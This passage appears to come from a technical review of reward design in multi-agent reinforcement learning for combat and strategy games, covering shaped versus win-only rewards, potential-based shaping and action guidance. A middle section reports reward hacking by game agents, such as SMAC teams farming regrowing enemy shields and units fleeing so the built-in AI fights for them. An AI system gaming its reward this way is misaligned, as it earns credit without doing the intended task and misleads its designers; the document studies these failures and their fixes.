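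In the one-on-one version, the agent with the win-or-lose reward learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while midway through training. OpenAI reports that the agent reached a TrueSkill of 70, about the level of a semi-professional player, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-on-one agent. OpenAI presented the 70 as a surprisingly good result for such a simple reward.

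For the five-a-side test, Berner and colleagues also lengthened the time horizon from 180 seconds to an hour. This was a sensible change, because with the shorter horizon a win 45 minutes away would have had no noticeable effect on the opening. But it means that the reward wasn't the only difference between the two runs. The win-only team learned much more slowly than the team with shaped rewards, but it reached a TrueSkill of 155. A scripted team that can beat beginners has a rating of about 100, so the win-only team would beat it almost every time. (The five-a-side ratings are on a different scale from the one-on-one ratings.)

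The win-only team played the beginning of the game less well, but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. One would expect this if the result of the game is a clearer signal about the last few minutes than about the first. The team's coordinated fights also show that agents can learn to fight as a team in Dota 2 without any points for health, kills or gold.

This seems at odds with SMAC, where QMIX and IPPO won no battles when trained on wins alone, even though the battles are much shorter. The most likely reason is that a SMAC team has to beat a competent scripted army before it gets its first reward. An agent that plays against itself faces an equally skilled opponent from the start, and one of the two teams wins every finished game, however badly both play, so the algorithm has wins and losses to compare from the beginning.

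An experiment in another ten-hero game shows how much harder a fixed opponent is. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), an untrained policy played 300 games from each side of the map and won none of them. On the stronger side, it destroyed an average of 0.17 towers per game, so a reward for destroying towers would have given it something to learn from even without a win.

Two projects on Generals.io, a strategy game in which players capture land and build up armies, suggest that shaping can help even when agents play against themselves. Both projects used a form of shaping designed to leave the best policy unchanged. The experiments were one-on-one, so they don't test teamwork.

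In *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), the agent trained without shaped rewards soon became too aggressive. It put nearly everything into gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players could hold it off by defending well. The researchers then added rewards for having more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent. The new agent took fewer risks, built up its position and won 71.9% of its games against the old one. Training on the outcome alone can also produce an agent that fights too much, and rewards for other kinds of progress can correct this.

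*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares eight training runs that differ only in whether they include shaping. The shaped agents were behind on average for the first 1,500 rounds, but by round 5,000 they won 75% of their games against the agents trained only on wins. The benefit came later in training, whereas shaping is usually meant to help most at the start, when wins are rare. In self-play, wins aren't rare.

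### Honor of Kings

In *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ye, Liu and colleagues trained agents to play one-on-one games of Honor of Kings, using a reward inspired by OpenAI Five's. The agents won 15 of 16 games against five top professionals and 2,096 of 2,100 against the public. A second Tencent project, *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), moved to teams of five and changed the reward.

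| Event | One against one (2019) | Five against five (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.5 | 1 |
| Helping to kill one | none | 1 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 |
| Damaging an enemy hero | none | 0.3 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Own health | 2 | 3 |
| Destroying the enemy's main building | no separate reward | 2.5 |

In the one-on-one version, the agent earns points as the enemy's towers and main building lose health, but none for the win itself. Destroying the main building ends the game, so the agent earns the last of these points at the moment it wins.

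The weight on a kill rose from −0.5 to 1, but the weights on gold and experience fell. A kill that brought 300 gold and 400 experience would be worth 5.1 points under the 2019 weights and 2.9 under those of 2020. A kill could therefore be worth less in the five-a-side game, despite its higher weight.

The point for helping with a kill is new and addresses a problem in *Battle*, where the agent that lands the last hit gets almost all the points. In the five-a-side game, a hero that weakens an enemy or holds it in place gets the same bonus as the one that finishes it off, although the gold and experience may still differ. OpenAI shared all rewards among the heroes to encourage them to help each other, whereas Tencent rewarded a particular kind of help directly. Tencent's method keeps each hero's reward close to its own actions, but a designer has to think of every kind of help that matters.

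### Separate predictions for separate rewards

The 2020 system sorts its rewards into five groups: farming (mainly gold and experience), kills and related events, damage and health, attacks on buildings, and winning. As in MAPPO, a neural network predicts the return, but instead of making one prediction for everything, it makes one for each group and combines them:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + w₄V₄ + w₅V₅

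Vₖ is the predicted return from reward group k, and wₖ is that group's weight. During training, the algorithm compares each prediction with the rewards received in its own group.

Gold comes in steadily and is fairly easy to predict, but a lost fight can change the number of kills within seconds. If the network made a single prediction, an unexpected death would show that the total was too high but not which part was wrong. With five predictions, the algorithm can correct the one for kills without changing the one for gold. This makes the agent's progress easier to judge, but the designer still decides how many kills a tower is worth by choosing the weights.

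In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a version with separate predictions reached a higher rating than one with a single prediction like OpenAI Five's, after the same amount of training. Both versions used the same rewards, so the test supports using separate predictions but not any particular choice of weights. *Hokoff* (2024), a collection of recorded Honor of Kings games for training agents, keeps the separate groups and makes the two sides' rewards add up to zero.

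The team of five agents won 40 of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 games against top-ranked players. Human teams usually start by spreading particular types of hero across the three lanes, but the agents seldom did. A professional coach called the agents' way of dividing gold and experience "a bit weird but effective", and saw a slight increase in both after trying some of it.

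The designers rewarded gold and experience because human players value them, but left the agents to work out which heroes should collect them, and where. At least in the opening, these dense rewards didn't confine the agents to solutions people already know, which is what Nimonkar and colleagues worry dense rewards do.

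## Unintended strategies that teams have learned

Agents that are free to find unfamiliar solutions can earn a high reward in ways their designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent trained on the game's score circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

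*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising behaviour by learning algorithms, includes that case and two from SMAC. In one SMAC case, teams kept enemies alive so that they could damage them again. In the other, teams trained without damage points got the game's own AI to fight for them. The collection also includes a single-agent case from a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. Many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, because the score rewarded kills as well as progress.

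### Letting enemy shields regrow

All Protoss units, including Zealots, have shields that regenerate, but their lost health doesn't come back. SMAC's default reward gives points for removing shields or health.

Mikayel Samvelyan, first author on the 2019 SMAC paper, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that teams trained on this reward passed up chances to kill Protoss units. Instead, they let the units' shields recover, shot them down again, and repeated the cycle. He doesn't say which maps or algorithms were involved, or how many battles the teams lost this way. His recollection was published about seven years after the SMAC paper, which doesn't mention the exploit in its sections on rewards and results.

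*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested the MA-Trace algorithm on 3s_vs_5z, a map where three Stalkers must kite five Zealots. After a little training, the team won almost every battle. Later, its average return rose quickly while its win rate fell and became unstable. The paper concludes that the team had "apparently" learned to keep Zealots alive for the sake of their shields.

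That conclusion is probably more certain than the wording suggests. To win, a team has to remove all the enemy's health and shields, so every win earns at least 20 points before discounting under SMAC's default reward. The Zealots can recover only by regrowing their shields, so a team that wins less often can raise its return well above that level only by removing regrown shields. However, the paper shows this pattern in one example of training, which isn't enough to establish how often teams learn to do this.

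### What a regrown shield is worth

A Zealot has a 50-point shield, so removing it after it regrows earns 50 points before scaling, five times the bonus for a kill. If all five Zealots on 3s_vs_5z regrow their shields and the team removes the shields again, it earns 250 points, more than the bonus for winning.

*UneVEn* describes an absolute value in SMAC's default reward, which may cause the code to reward the team when enemy shields regrow as well. If nobody shoots and the shields regrow by 10 points in total, the damage is −10, but the reward is +10. The team then gets another 10 points for shooting off the regrown shields.

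The code adds up the changes in health and shields across all enemies before it takes the absolute value, so damage and regrowth that happen at the same time offset each other. If the team removes 10 points from one Zealot while the other four regrow a total of 6, it earns only 4. It earns more if all its units stop shooting, wait for the shields to recover and then attack again, which is the cycle Samvelyan describes.

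The table shows what a team earns, before scaling and discounting, when shields regrow fully and the team removes them again.

| How the reward treats regrowth | One Zealot | Five Zealots |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50 | 250 |
| Takes the absolute value of the total change | up to 100 | up to 500 |
| Subtracts it | 0 | 0 |

*SMAClite* describes the default reward as the health and shields removed, which would put SMAC in the first row. *UneVEn*'s more detailed description puts it in the second row. Turning on SMAC's optional loss penalties removes the absolute value, which moves SMAC to the third row. The equation in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* counts only health, so under it a team would earn nothing for removing a shield.

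*AI Finds A Way* reports that the researchers patched the shield exploit but doesn't explain what they changed. The patch doesn't seem to have removed the incentive from the version that other researchers used. *UneVEn* described the absolute value in 2020, MA-Trace's return and win rate diverged in 2021, and *SMAClite* still warned in 2023 that regrowth could push a team's total above 20.

### When waiting for shields pays

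A team can collect these points and still win. Battles on 3s_vs_5z can last 250 steps, and kiting the Zealots to death takes at least 100, so a team may have up to 150 steps to spare. Suppose each round of letting all five shields regrow and then removing them takes 70 steps. The team could fit in two extra rounds and then kill the Zealots just before time runs out. Even if the reward ignored regrowth, the team would earn 1,500 points instead of 1,000, or 30 instead of 20 on SMAC's scale. Without discounting, a team that can do this reliably gets the highest return by delaying its win for as long as possible.

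Each extra round gives the Zealots another chance to catch a Stalker, and the battle counts as a defeat if time runs out, but the reward can still make the risk worthwhile. Suppose all five Zealots have lost their shields but still have full health. Killing them is worth 500 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for the win, or 750 in total. Another round of shields is worth 250. If the team then either kills all five Zealots or gets none of the 750 points, the extra round raises its average return as long as it lowers the chance of winning by less than about 33 percentage points. A team can therefore earn more on average while losing many battles that it could have won.

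Discounting works against the exploit. At SMAC's discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduces the value of everything that follows by 1%. Let V be the points for finishing the battle now, C the extra points from another round of shields, and T the number of steps the round takes. Waiting pays if

γᵀ(V + C) > V

which means that

T < ln(1 + C/V) / (−ln γ)

The next table applies this to Zealots that have full health but no shields.

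| Zealots left | Treatment of regrowth | V | C | Longest round that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ignored | 310 | 50 | 14 steps |
| One | Absolute value | 310 | 100 | 27 steps |
| Five | Ignored | 750 | 250 | 28 steps |
| Five | Absolute value | 750 | 500 | 50 steps |

The calculation assumes that the team immediately receives all the points for finishing, but receives all the points for the extra round only when that round ends. Both assumptions make waiting look less attractive than it is. Killing five Zealots takes time, which lowers the value of finishing now, and any points for regrowth arrive before the round ends.

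Even so, a team that is sure to win has little reason to wait for the last Zealot's shield unless it regrows quickly. It has more reason to keep several Zealots alive, because their shields can regrow at the same time. A team that is likely to lose has the most to gain from waiting. If it could kill the last Zealot only one time in five, trying to finish would earn 62 points on average, and waiting for the shield would be the better choice even if the round took 58 steps.

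The incentive also depends on the map. In 6h_vs_8z, six Hydralisks face eight Zealots, whose shields are together worth 400 points a round, twice the win bonus. But D4MARL's documentation page *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* lists a time limit of 150 steps for this map, which leaves less time to collect those points.

Teams gain much less reward from keeping Zerg units alive, because these units regain only 0.38 health per second, according to *JaxMARL* (2023), the paper that introduced SMAX. A Zergling would need about a minute and a half to regain its full 35 health. SMAX leaves out both Zerg regeneration and Protoss shields, and gives Protoss units more health to compensate. The paper's stated reason is simplicity, but the change also leaves SMAX teams with no shields to exploit.

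### The same calculation for MAgent2's *Battle*

Enemies also recover health in *Battle*, the MAgent2 game in which each agent earns its own points. The following is calculated from the game's published rules, not observed in trained agents.

Each hit removes 2 of the target's 10 health and earns the attacker 0.1 points after the penalty for attacking. Agents regain 0.1 health each turn, so an attacker that keeps an enemy alive instead of killing it can land one extra hit every 20 turns and earn another 0.1 points.

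Over the same 20 turns, the per-turn penalty takes 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 points from the agent. This exactly cancels the gain if killing the enemy would end the game. If other enemies are still alive, the agent receives the penalty either way, so the extra hit still gives it a small gain.

The gain from waiting is too small to matter much. Over a full game of 1,000 turns, an enemy can regain 100 health, enough for 50 extra hits worth 5 points in total. Killing a fresh enemy takes five hits and earns 5.5 points, so an agent would do better to kill one enemy and move on to another. Discounting also favours killing quickly. At a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a 5.1-point final hit by 20 turns reduces its value by about 0.9 points, nine times what the extra hit earns. Waiting would increase the agent's return only with a discount factor above about 0.999. The agent also risks losing the kill to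 a teammate while it waits.

Opponents in *Battle* regain health, so Farama Foundation advises players to kill them quickly, and the reward encourages this. The reward differs from SMAC's mainly in the size of the kill bonus relative to the points for damage. In *Battle*, the bonus is ten times the points for the five hits needed to kill an enemy, after subtracting the penalty for attacking. In SMAC, a Zealot is worth 150 points for damage and 10 for the kill.

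*Battle* has another weakness in theory. An agent loses points for dying but not for being wounded, so two opponents could both collect points by taking turns hitting each other and recovering. Subtracting the enemy's rewards, as OpenAI Five did, would cancel those gains.

### Getting the game's AI to fight

Without damage points, a team can't exploit shields, but it can still find other shortcuts. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's authors, describes one in *AI Finds A Way*. In early experiments without reward shaping, the rewards went up, and the researchers thought their teams were learning to fight. They then found that the units had learned to run out of the area in which the learning software could control them, so that StarCraft II's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

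An untrained team might learn this because it can hand control to the built-in AI just by walking far enough, whereas to win by itself it has to make many coordinated shots by chance. If the built-in AI then fought an equal army under the same AI, it would win about half the time, but QMIX won no battles when Zhang and colleagues trained it with a win-or-lose reward.

The shield exploit widens the gap between return and win rate, so a researcher who plots the two can notice it. Running out of the area raises both return and win rate, and the researchers found it only by looking at the units' behaviour.

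The collection classes the shield case as reward hacking and this one as exploiting a weakness in the environment, because winning was the intended goal. The researchers fixed it by changing how SMAC handled the boundary. According to the collection, the case would have counted as reward hacking if they had instead penalised the agents for handing over control. But the choice of fix doesn't change what the team did. In both cases, the team earned its reward without learning the skill that SMAC was meant to teach.

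The order of events is slightly unclear. *AI Finds A Way* places this exploit after the fix for the shields, while Foerster refers to "the first experiments" without reward shaping. The two accounts can both be true if the researchers tried damage rewards first and then ran their first experiments without them.

The evidence for this exploit is thinner than for the shields. Foerster gives no map, algorithm or win rate, and there seems to be no published measurement like MA-Trace's. The 2019 paper's sections on rewards and results don't mention the exploit. In its appendix, however, Samvelyan and colleagues write that they turned off automatic return fire to limit the built-in AI's influence, so that agents would explore tactics themselves. The instructions for making new maps in WhiRL's *SMAC*, the benchmark's public code repository, also call for special units that never start attacking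 by themselves. These design choices fit Foerster's story but don't confirm it, because idle units that shoot back are a different problem from units that leave the controllable area.

*AI Finds A Way* has a similar case from a team game without combat. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. The playing area had no edge at first, so the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

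The teams later found faults in the simulated physics. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer walls so that the seekers couldn't use them.

### Staying out of the fight

*TABX* (2026), which introduces a fast battle simulator, reports that a negative reward for losing often makes agents overly cautious, so they avoid combat. Teams in the simulator receive 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, on top of a damage reward.

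Suppose the final reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw, and a battle that runs out of time with both sides unharmed counts as a draw. A team that fights and wins with probability p earns an average final reward of 2p − 1, so hiding earns more than fighting if the team would win less than half its battles, and an untrained team would usually win far fewer than that.

*TABX* uses a tie-breaking rule to discourage hiding. When time runs out, the side with a larger share of its health left wins, and if the two sides are equal, the learning team loses. A team that hides throughout therefore gets −1, the same final reward as a team that dies fighting. However, a team with faster units could still land one shot, stay out of reach for the rest of the battle and win on health.

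The damage reward in *TABX* is the change in the team's average health minus the change in the enemy's. When an enemy regains health, the team loses as much reward as it would gain by removing that health again, apart from discounting, so teams have no reason to let enemies recover.

### Exploiting a scripted opponent

SMAC teams can also win by exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's script. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the default script orders enemy units to attack towards the learning team's starting point and fight any opponents they see on the way. If the team has moved out of sight, some of the enemies reach that point and get stuck there, and the team can then attack them one by one. The paper reports that many algorithms win this way on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where eight units face nine.

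The advantage of separating the enemy can be large. In the earlier example of five units against five enemies with 50 health each, the enemies fire 15 shots if they all fight at once and the team focuses its fire. If they come one at a time, each enemy dies in the first volley after firing a single shot, for a total of five.

This trick might also help explain why QMIX's results on 3s5z_vs_3s6z varied so much between runs in the test with reduced sight. In some runs, the team may have learned to separate the enemy and won regularly, while in others it kept losing to the larger army. We can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' figures whether this happened.

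Teams have also learned to exploit how enemies choose targets. On 2m_vs_1z, two Marines fight a Zealot that turns towards whichever Marine is attacking it. The Marines learn to take turns shooting, so the Zealot keeps changing direction. When Deng and colleagues made the Zealot stick to one target, five algorithms trained against the new script won none of their battles. The Marine under attack now had to keep retreating while the other shot, which requires much more precise control.

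SMACv2 has a different enemy script but a similar weakness. Its enemies chase the nearest unit anywhere on the map, and *JaxMARL* notes that they can switch back and forth between two units that are about equally close. A team can therefore learn to exploit the script even in randomised battles.

None of these tricks depends on damage points. They help the team win the battle, so a reward for winning alone would encourage them too. Whether they are exploits is also debatable. A human player would separate the enemy army or distract a Zealot, and the designers expected teams in 3s_vs_5z to take advantage of the way Zealots chase them. The tricks are mainly a problem if researchers treat the win rate as a measure of general fighting skill.

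Deng and colleagues trained teams against SMAC's default script for ten million steps, then tested them against a mixture of new scripts to see how far the skills carry over. On 12 of 23 maps, none of the four algorithms won a battle. The table shows win rates against the new scripts for QMIX teams trained against the default script and for QMIX teams trained directly against the new ones.

| Map | Trained against default script | Trained against new scripts |
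|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1.2% | 99.4% |
| 25m | 0% | 78.1% |
| MMM | 0% | 98.8% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 33.6% | 99.1% |
| 3s_vs_4z | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 53.1% | 34.4% |

The right-hand column shows that QMIX can learn to beat the new scripts on most of these maps, so the strength of the new opponents doesn't fully explain the zeros. But the zeros don't prove that the teams were exploiting a flaw in the old script, because a team that had learned sound tactics against one style of play could also fail against another.

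Deng and colleagues showed why in a second experiment. On 10m_vs_11m, they trained teams against enemies that always attacked the nearest unit, enemies that always attacked the weakest, and enemies that chose one of these two rules at random. QMIX and MAPPO won all or nearly all their battles against either fixed rule within two million steps, but only 37% and 39% against the mixture. When enemies attack the nearest unit, a wounded Marine should step back. When they attack the weakest, it should move forward to draw their fire while its teammates shoot. A team that has learned one response will do the wrong thing against the other type of enemy.

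Kiting seems to transfer better. QMIX teams trained on 3s_vs_5z against the default script won 53% of their battles against the new scripts, more than teams trained against those scripts did. Deng and colleagues suggest that three Stalkers can beat three Zealots by attacking aggressively but must kite properly to beat five, and that proper kiting works against many opponents. They say that win rates rise with the number of Zealots, which is true of only two of the four algorithms, MAPPO and QPLEX. QMIX did best against four Zealots, and HAPPO won 37% of its battles against three Zealots and none against four or five.

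## Ways to keep a shaped reward tied to winning

The default SMAC reward gave teams points for damage whether or not it brought them closer to winning, so they had a reason to let enemy shields regrow. A larger win bonus can weaken this incentive. Under Farquhar and colleagues' formula, for example, a losing team earns less than 5 of the 13 available points. But the formula still rewards a team for doing well in a battle it loses. In theory, potential-based shaping removes that reward completely.

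### Points that cancel out

Agents learned to repeat the same actions to collect shaping rewards long before SMAC. Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned points for riding towards a goal and lost none for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

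Klassen uses a simpler version to show what went wrong. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains an extra 3 for a step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent can gain points forever without reaching the goal. If the agent also loses an extra 3 points for a step back, it loses 2 points over the two steps, the same as without the extra reward.

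Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that is higher when the state looks more promising. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives its original reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the learning algorithm uses. Over a battle of three steps, the extra rewards add up to

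(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In a battle of N steps, the same cancellation gives

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The team can't influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state is set before the team acts. If Φ(s_N) is zero at the end of every battle, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

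### Why the potential must be zero at the end

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that an agent can learn to choose a worse outcome if the potential of the final state isn't zero. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.99, the shaped rewards are 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for the first and 990 for the second, so the agent learns to choose the second.

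Setting only the last shaping reward to zero, which Grześ had proposed in earlier work, doesn't fix this. The states just before the end could have the same unequal potentials, and the agent would still be drawn to the wrong one. The final state's potential has to be zero, so that the last step cancels whatever shaping reward the agent has gained on the way.

The rule also applies when a battle ends because time runs out. Otherwise, a team could wound a few enemies, run away until the time limit and keep the points. If the battle continues, the same state can have its usual potential.

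### Applying this to enemy health

Suppose a team earns 200 points for winning and nothing else. The designer adds potential-based shaping, where the potential equals the enemy health and shields the team has removed so far, minus whatever has regrown. The potential becomes zero when the battle ends.

The next table applies this to the three-against-three Marine battle, with 45 health per Marine and no discounting. The middle column shows a reward that adds points for damage and never removes them.

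| Outcome | Win bonus plus damage | Win bonus plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Rout | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow loss | 130 | 0 |
| Narrow win | 335 | 200 |

With potential-based shaping, the team in the narrow loss still earns 130 points as it fights, but loses them all on the last step. In the narrow win, the final shot earns the bonus of 200 and removes the 130 points collected before it, so the reward for that shot is 70. The risky manoeuvre from the earlier examples is better than a reliable narrow loss at any success rate above zero. With the damage reward in the middle column, it would have to work 39% of the time.

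The team also no longer gains reward by letting enemy shields regrow and then removing them again. If five enemy Zealots regrow 50 points of shield each, the team loses 250 points of reward, then gets 250 back for removing the shields. A reward that counts only damage would give the team 250 points for the same cycle.

With discounting, waiting lowers the team's return. Suppose the team has removed all five shields, so the potential is 250, and could win immediately. Its return from that point would be 200 − 250 = −50. If it first spends 28 steps letting the shields regrow and shooting them down again, the win is worth 200 × 0.99²⁸, or about 151, and the return is 151 − 250 = −99. Waiting therefore lowers the return by 49 points, the same as under a reward for winning alone. Under a damage reward that ignores regrowth, the points for shooting the shields down again could make up for that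 loss.

Subtracting regrowth from damage, as SMAC does when its loss penalties are on, also stops agents from gaining reward by repeating the cycle. But agents still keep the points for damage when they lose a battle. This method also leaves out the discount factor, using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which Grześ shows can change the best policy when later rewards are discounted.

A designer can treat kills and the team's own losses in the same way. Ng and colleagues show how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from completed subgoals, and a dead enemy is a natural subgoal in a battle. If the potential falls when the team loses health, the team loses points during the fight but gets them back at the end. A crushing defeat and a battle spent hiding then both earn zero, whereas under SMAC's loss penalties hiding scores higher.

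### What the team can still learn from damage

Shaping can help even if a narrow loss earns no more than a rout, because the algorithm receives the points for damage immediately and takes time to learn that it will lose them again.

Q-learning keeps a value estimate for each action in each state. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend an earlier proof from one agent to several, showing that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same choices as one without it whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and experience gradually corrects it.

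This limitation is serious in combat games because a team that never wins will eventually learn to expect the same result from every state, however much damage it has dealt, and the guess will lose its influence. The team has to start winning before that happens. The two Generals.io projects avoided this difficulty because their agents played against themselves, so wins were common from the start. An ordinary damage reward, by contrast, favours a close defeat over a rout throughout training, which helps weak teams but can also teach them to lose narrowly.

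The benefit also depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms score an action by the complete return that follows it. Shaping lowers that return by Φ(s) for every action available in state s, so on average it doesn't change how the actions compare. Like the baseline in COMA, it can reduce noise but doesn't change the average direction of learning. Shaping can help more when an algorithm scores an action by the next reward plus an estimate of later rewards, because those estimates are poor at the start of training.

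A good potential makes the first guess more accurate. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the highest return the agent can expect from each state. With that potential, the best action in every state has an average shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative average, so an agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. However, a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train the agent.

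Enemy health is a crude substitute for a team's chance of winning. A team that has dealt 100 damage gets the same potential whether it has three Marines left or a single wounded one, although it is much more likely to win with three. An estimate of the team's probability of winning, multiplied by the win bonus, would be a better potential, but it requires a way to estimate that probability.

Even the zero point of the potential matters. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the original rewards, and that shifting the whole potential up or down can increase it without changing which states the potential favours. In the three-Marine battle, for instance, a designer could use minus the enemy's remaining health instead of the damage dealt so far. The two potentials differ by a constant 135 until the battle ends. At a discount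 factor of 0.99, this is what a Marine's first action earns in shaping points:

| Potential | Standing still | A hit for 6 damage |
|---|---|---|
| Damage dealt so far | 0 | 5.94 |
| Minus remaining enemy health | 1.35 | 7.29 |

A hit earns 5.94 points more than standing still under both potentials. But if the agent starts with an estimate of zero for every action and happens to stand still first, it gets 1.35 points under the second potential. Standing still then looks better than shooting, which the agent hasn't tried, and it may stand still many times before random exploration corrects the mistake.

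### Several agents and more than one stable outcome

In a team, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so Devlin and Kudenko look at Nash equilibria. These are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

Potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. If the teammates' policies stay fixed, shaping changes an agent's return by −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state, whichever policy the agent chooses. A change of policy that didn't raise its return before shaping therefore doesn't raise it afterwards. Grześ notes that another proof covers agents with different potentials. A designer could therefore use a potential based on teammates' health to give a Medivac early feedback for healing without changing the equilibria.

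Shaping also doesn't remove bad equilibria, though it can change how likely the team is to end up in one. In the earlier example of two Marines that lose 15 points if one attacks alone, holding back together is a Nash equilibrium because neither Marine gains by attacking while the other waits, and it remains one after shaping.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe path worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky path, each agent chooses one of two actions, and they earn 10 points if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Matching is the best result, but while the second agent still chooses at random, the risky path averages zero points. This is another example of relative overgeneralisation, with the safe path playing the role that holding back played earlier.

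In one experiment, pairs of Q-learning agents trained 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each. Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risky path and match their actions 72% of the time. They learned to do this every time when the potential was higher on the risky path and highest after a match. When the potential was highest after a mismatch, they always settled on the safe path. All the agents still reached one of the original equilibria, but the proof that shaping preserves those equilibria doesn't guarantee that a team with a poor potential will learn the best one.

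The agents with the bad potential also settled sooner, after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 without shaping. After 2,000 episodes, the agents with the good potential were already more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became.

In a fourth test, the agents received ordinary bonuses that they never had to give back, including 10 points for taking the risky path and 30 for a mismatch. They learned to mismatch, which isn't an equilibrium of the original game. The comparison with the bad potential isn't quite fair, however, because that potential gave the mismatch a value of only 15. With a bonus of 15 instead of 30, a mismatch would have earned −10 + 10 + 15 = 15 points and a match 10 + 10 = 20, so the agents would still have had a reason to match. A large enough ordinary bonus can create a bad equilibrium, but a potential that returns to zero can't, whatever its size.

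Grześ uses the same game to show why that condition also matters for teams. Mismatching becomes a new equilibrium if the game stops as soon as the agents see their result and the mismatch state has a potential above 20 while every other state has a potential of zero.

### Action guidance

Potential-based shaping restricts which shaped rewards a designer can use. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) allows any shaped reward but uses it to train only an auxiliary agent. The main agent, which is the one intended for use, learns only from the sparse reward. At first, the auxiliary agent makes most of the decisions for both.

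They tested the method in microRTS, a simplified strategy game in which a player harvests resources, builds barracks, produces units and attacks. A single controller gives orders to one unit at a time, so it doesn't have to coordinate with other learning agents.

The failure they wanted to prevent is clearest in their production task. The true objective was to produce combat units, worth 1 point each. The shaped reward gave 7 points for a combat unit and 1 point each for harvesting a resource, bringing it back and constructing a building. An agent trained on those points harvested everything on the map before it started producing combat units, so it would have had no army if an enemy had attacked early.

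At the start of training with action guidance, the auxiliary agent chooses the action 95% of the time. After a set period, its share falls steadily, usually to zero. Both agents learn from the same games, each using its own reward. If the auxiliary agent finds a way to win, the main agent can learn from that win without ever being rewarded for harvesting.

The main agent needs a correction because it learns from actions it didn't choose. For each action, the algorithm divides the probability that the main agent would have chosen it by the probability that the auxiliary agent would, then multiplies the update by this ratio. If the main agent attacks 20% of the time in some situation and the auxiliary 40%, the algorithm halves the update. Multiplying the ratios together over a whole game would make the updates extremely noisy, so Huang and Ontañón use a separate ratio for each step and limit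 its effect. This makes learning more stable, but the correction is only approximate.

### Results in microRTS

The table shows the average score on the true objective over ten training runs. The first task was to cross the map and attack, with 1 point per valid attack. In the last task, the agent played a full match against a bot that acted at random but favoured attacking and harvesting, and earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A "slow" handover took nine million steps and a "fast" one 1.8 million. In the "shared" version, the auxiliary kept half of the decisions permanently. With "skipping", an agent ignored any batch of experience in which it received no reward.

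| Training method | Attacking | Combat units | Full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Guidance, slow | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Guidance, slow, with skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Guidance, fast | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Guidance, fast, with skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Guidance, shared | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |
| Guidance, shared, with skipping | 10.67 | 9.36 | 0.30 |

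The full match gives the best evidence for the method. The agent scored 0.52, which means it won between 52% and 76% of its matches, depending on how many were draws. It almost always learned to attack immediately with its workers, an efficient way to beat a random opponent. In one recorded match, it was about to win at time step 440, while an agent trained on the shaped reward had built workers, barracks and an army but still hadn't won at step 6,000.

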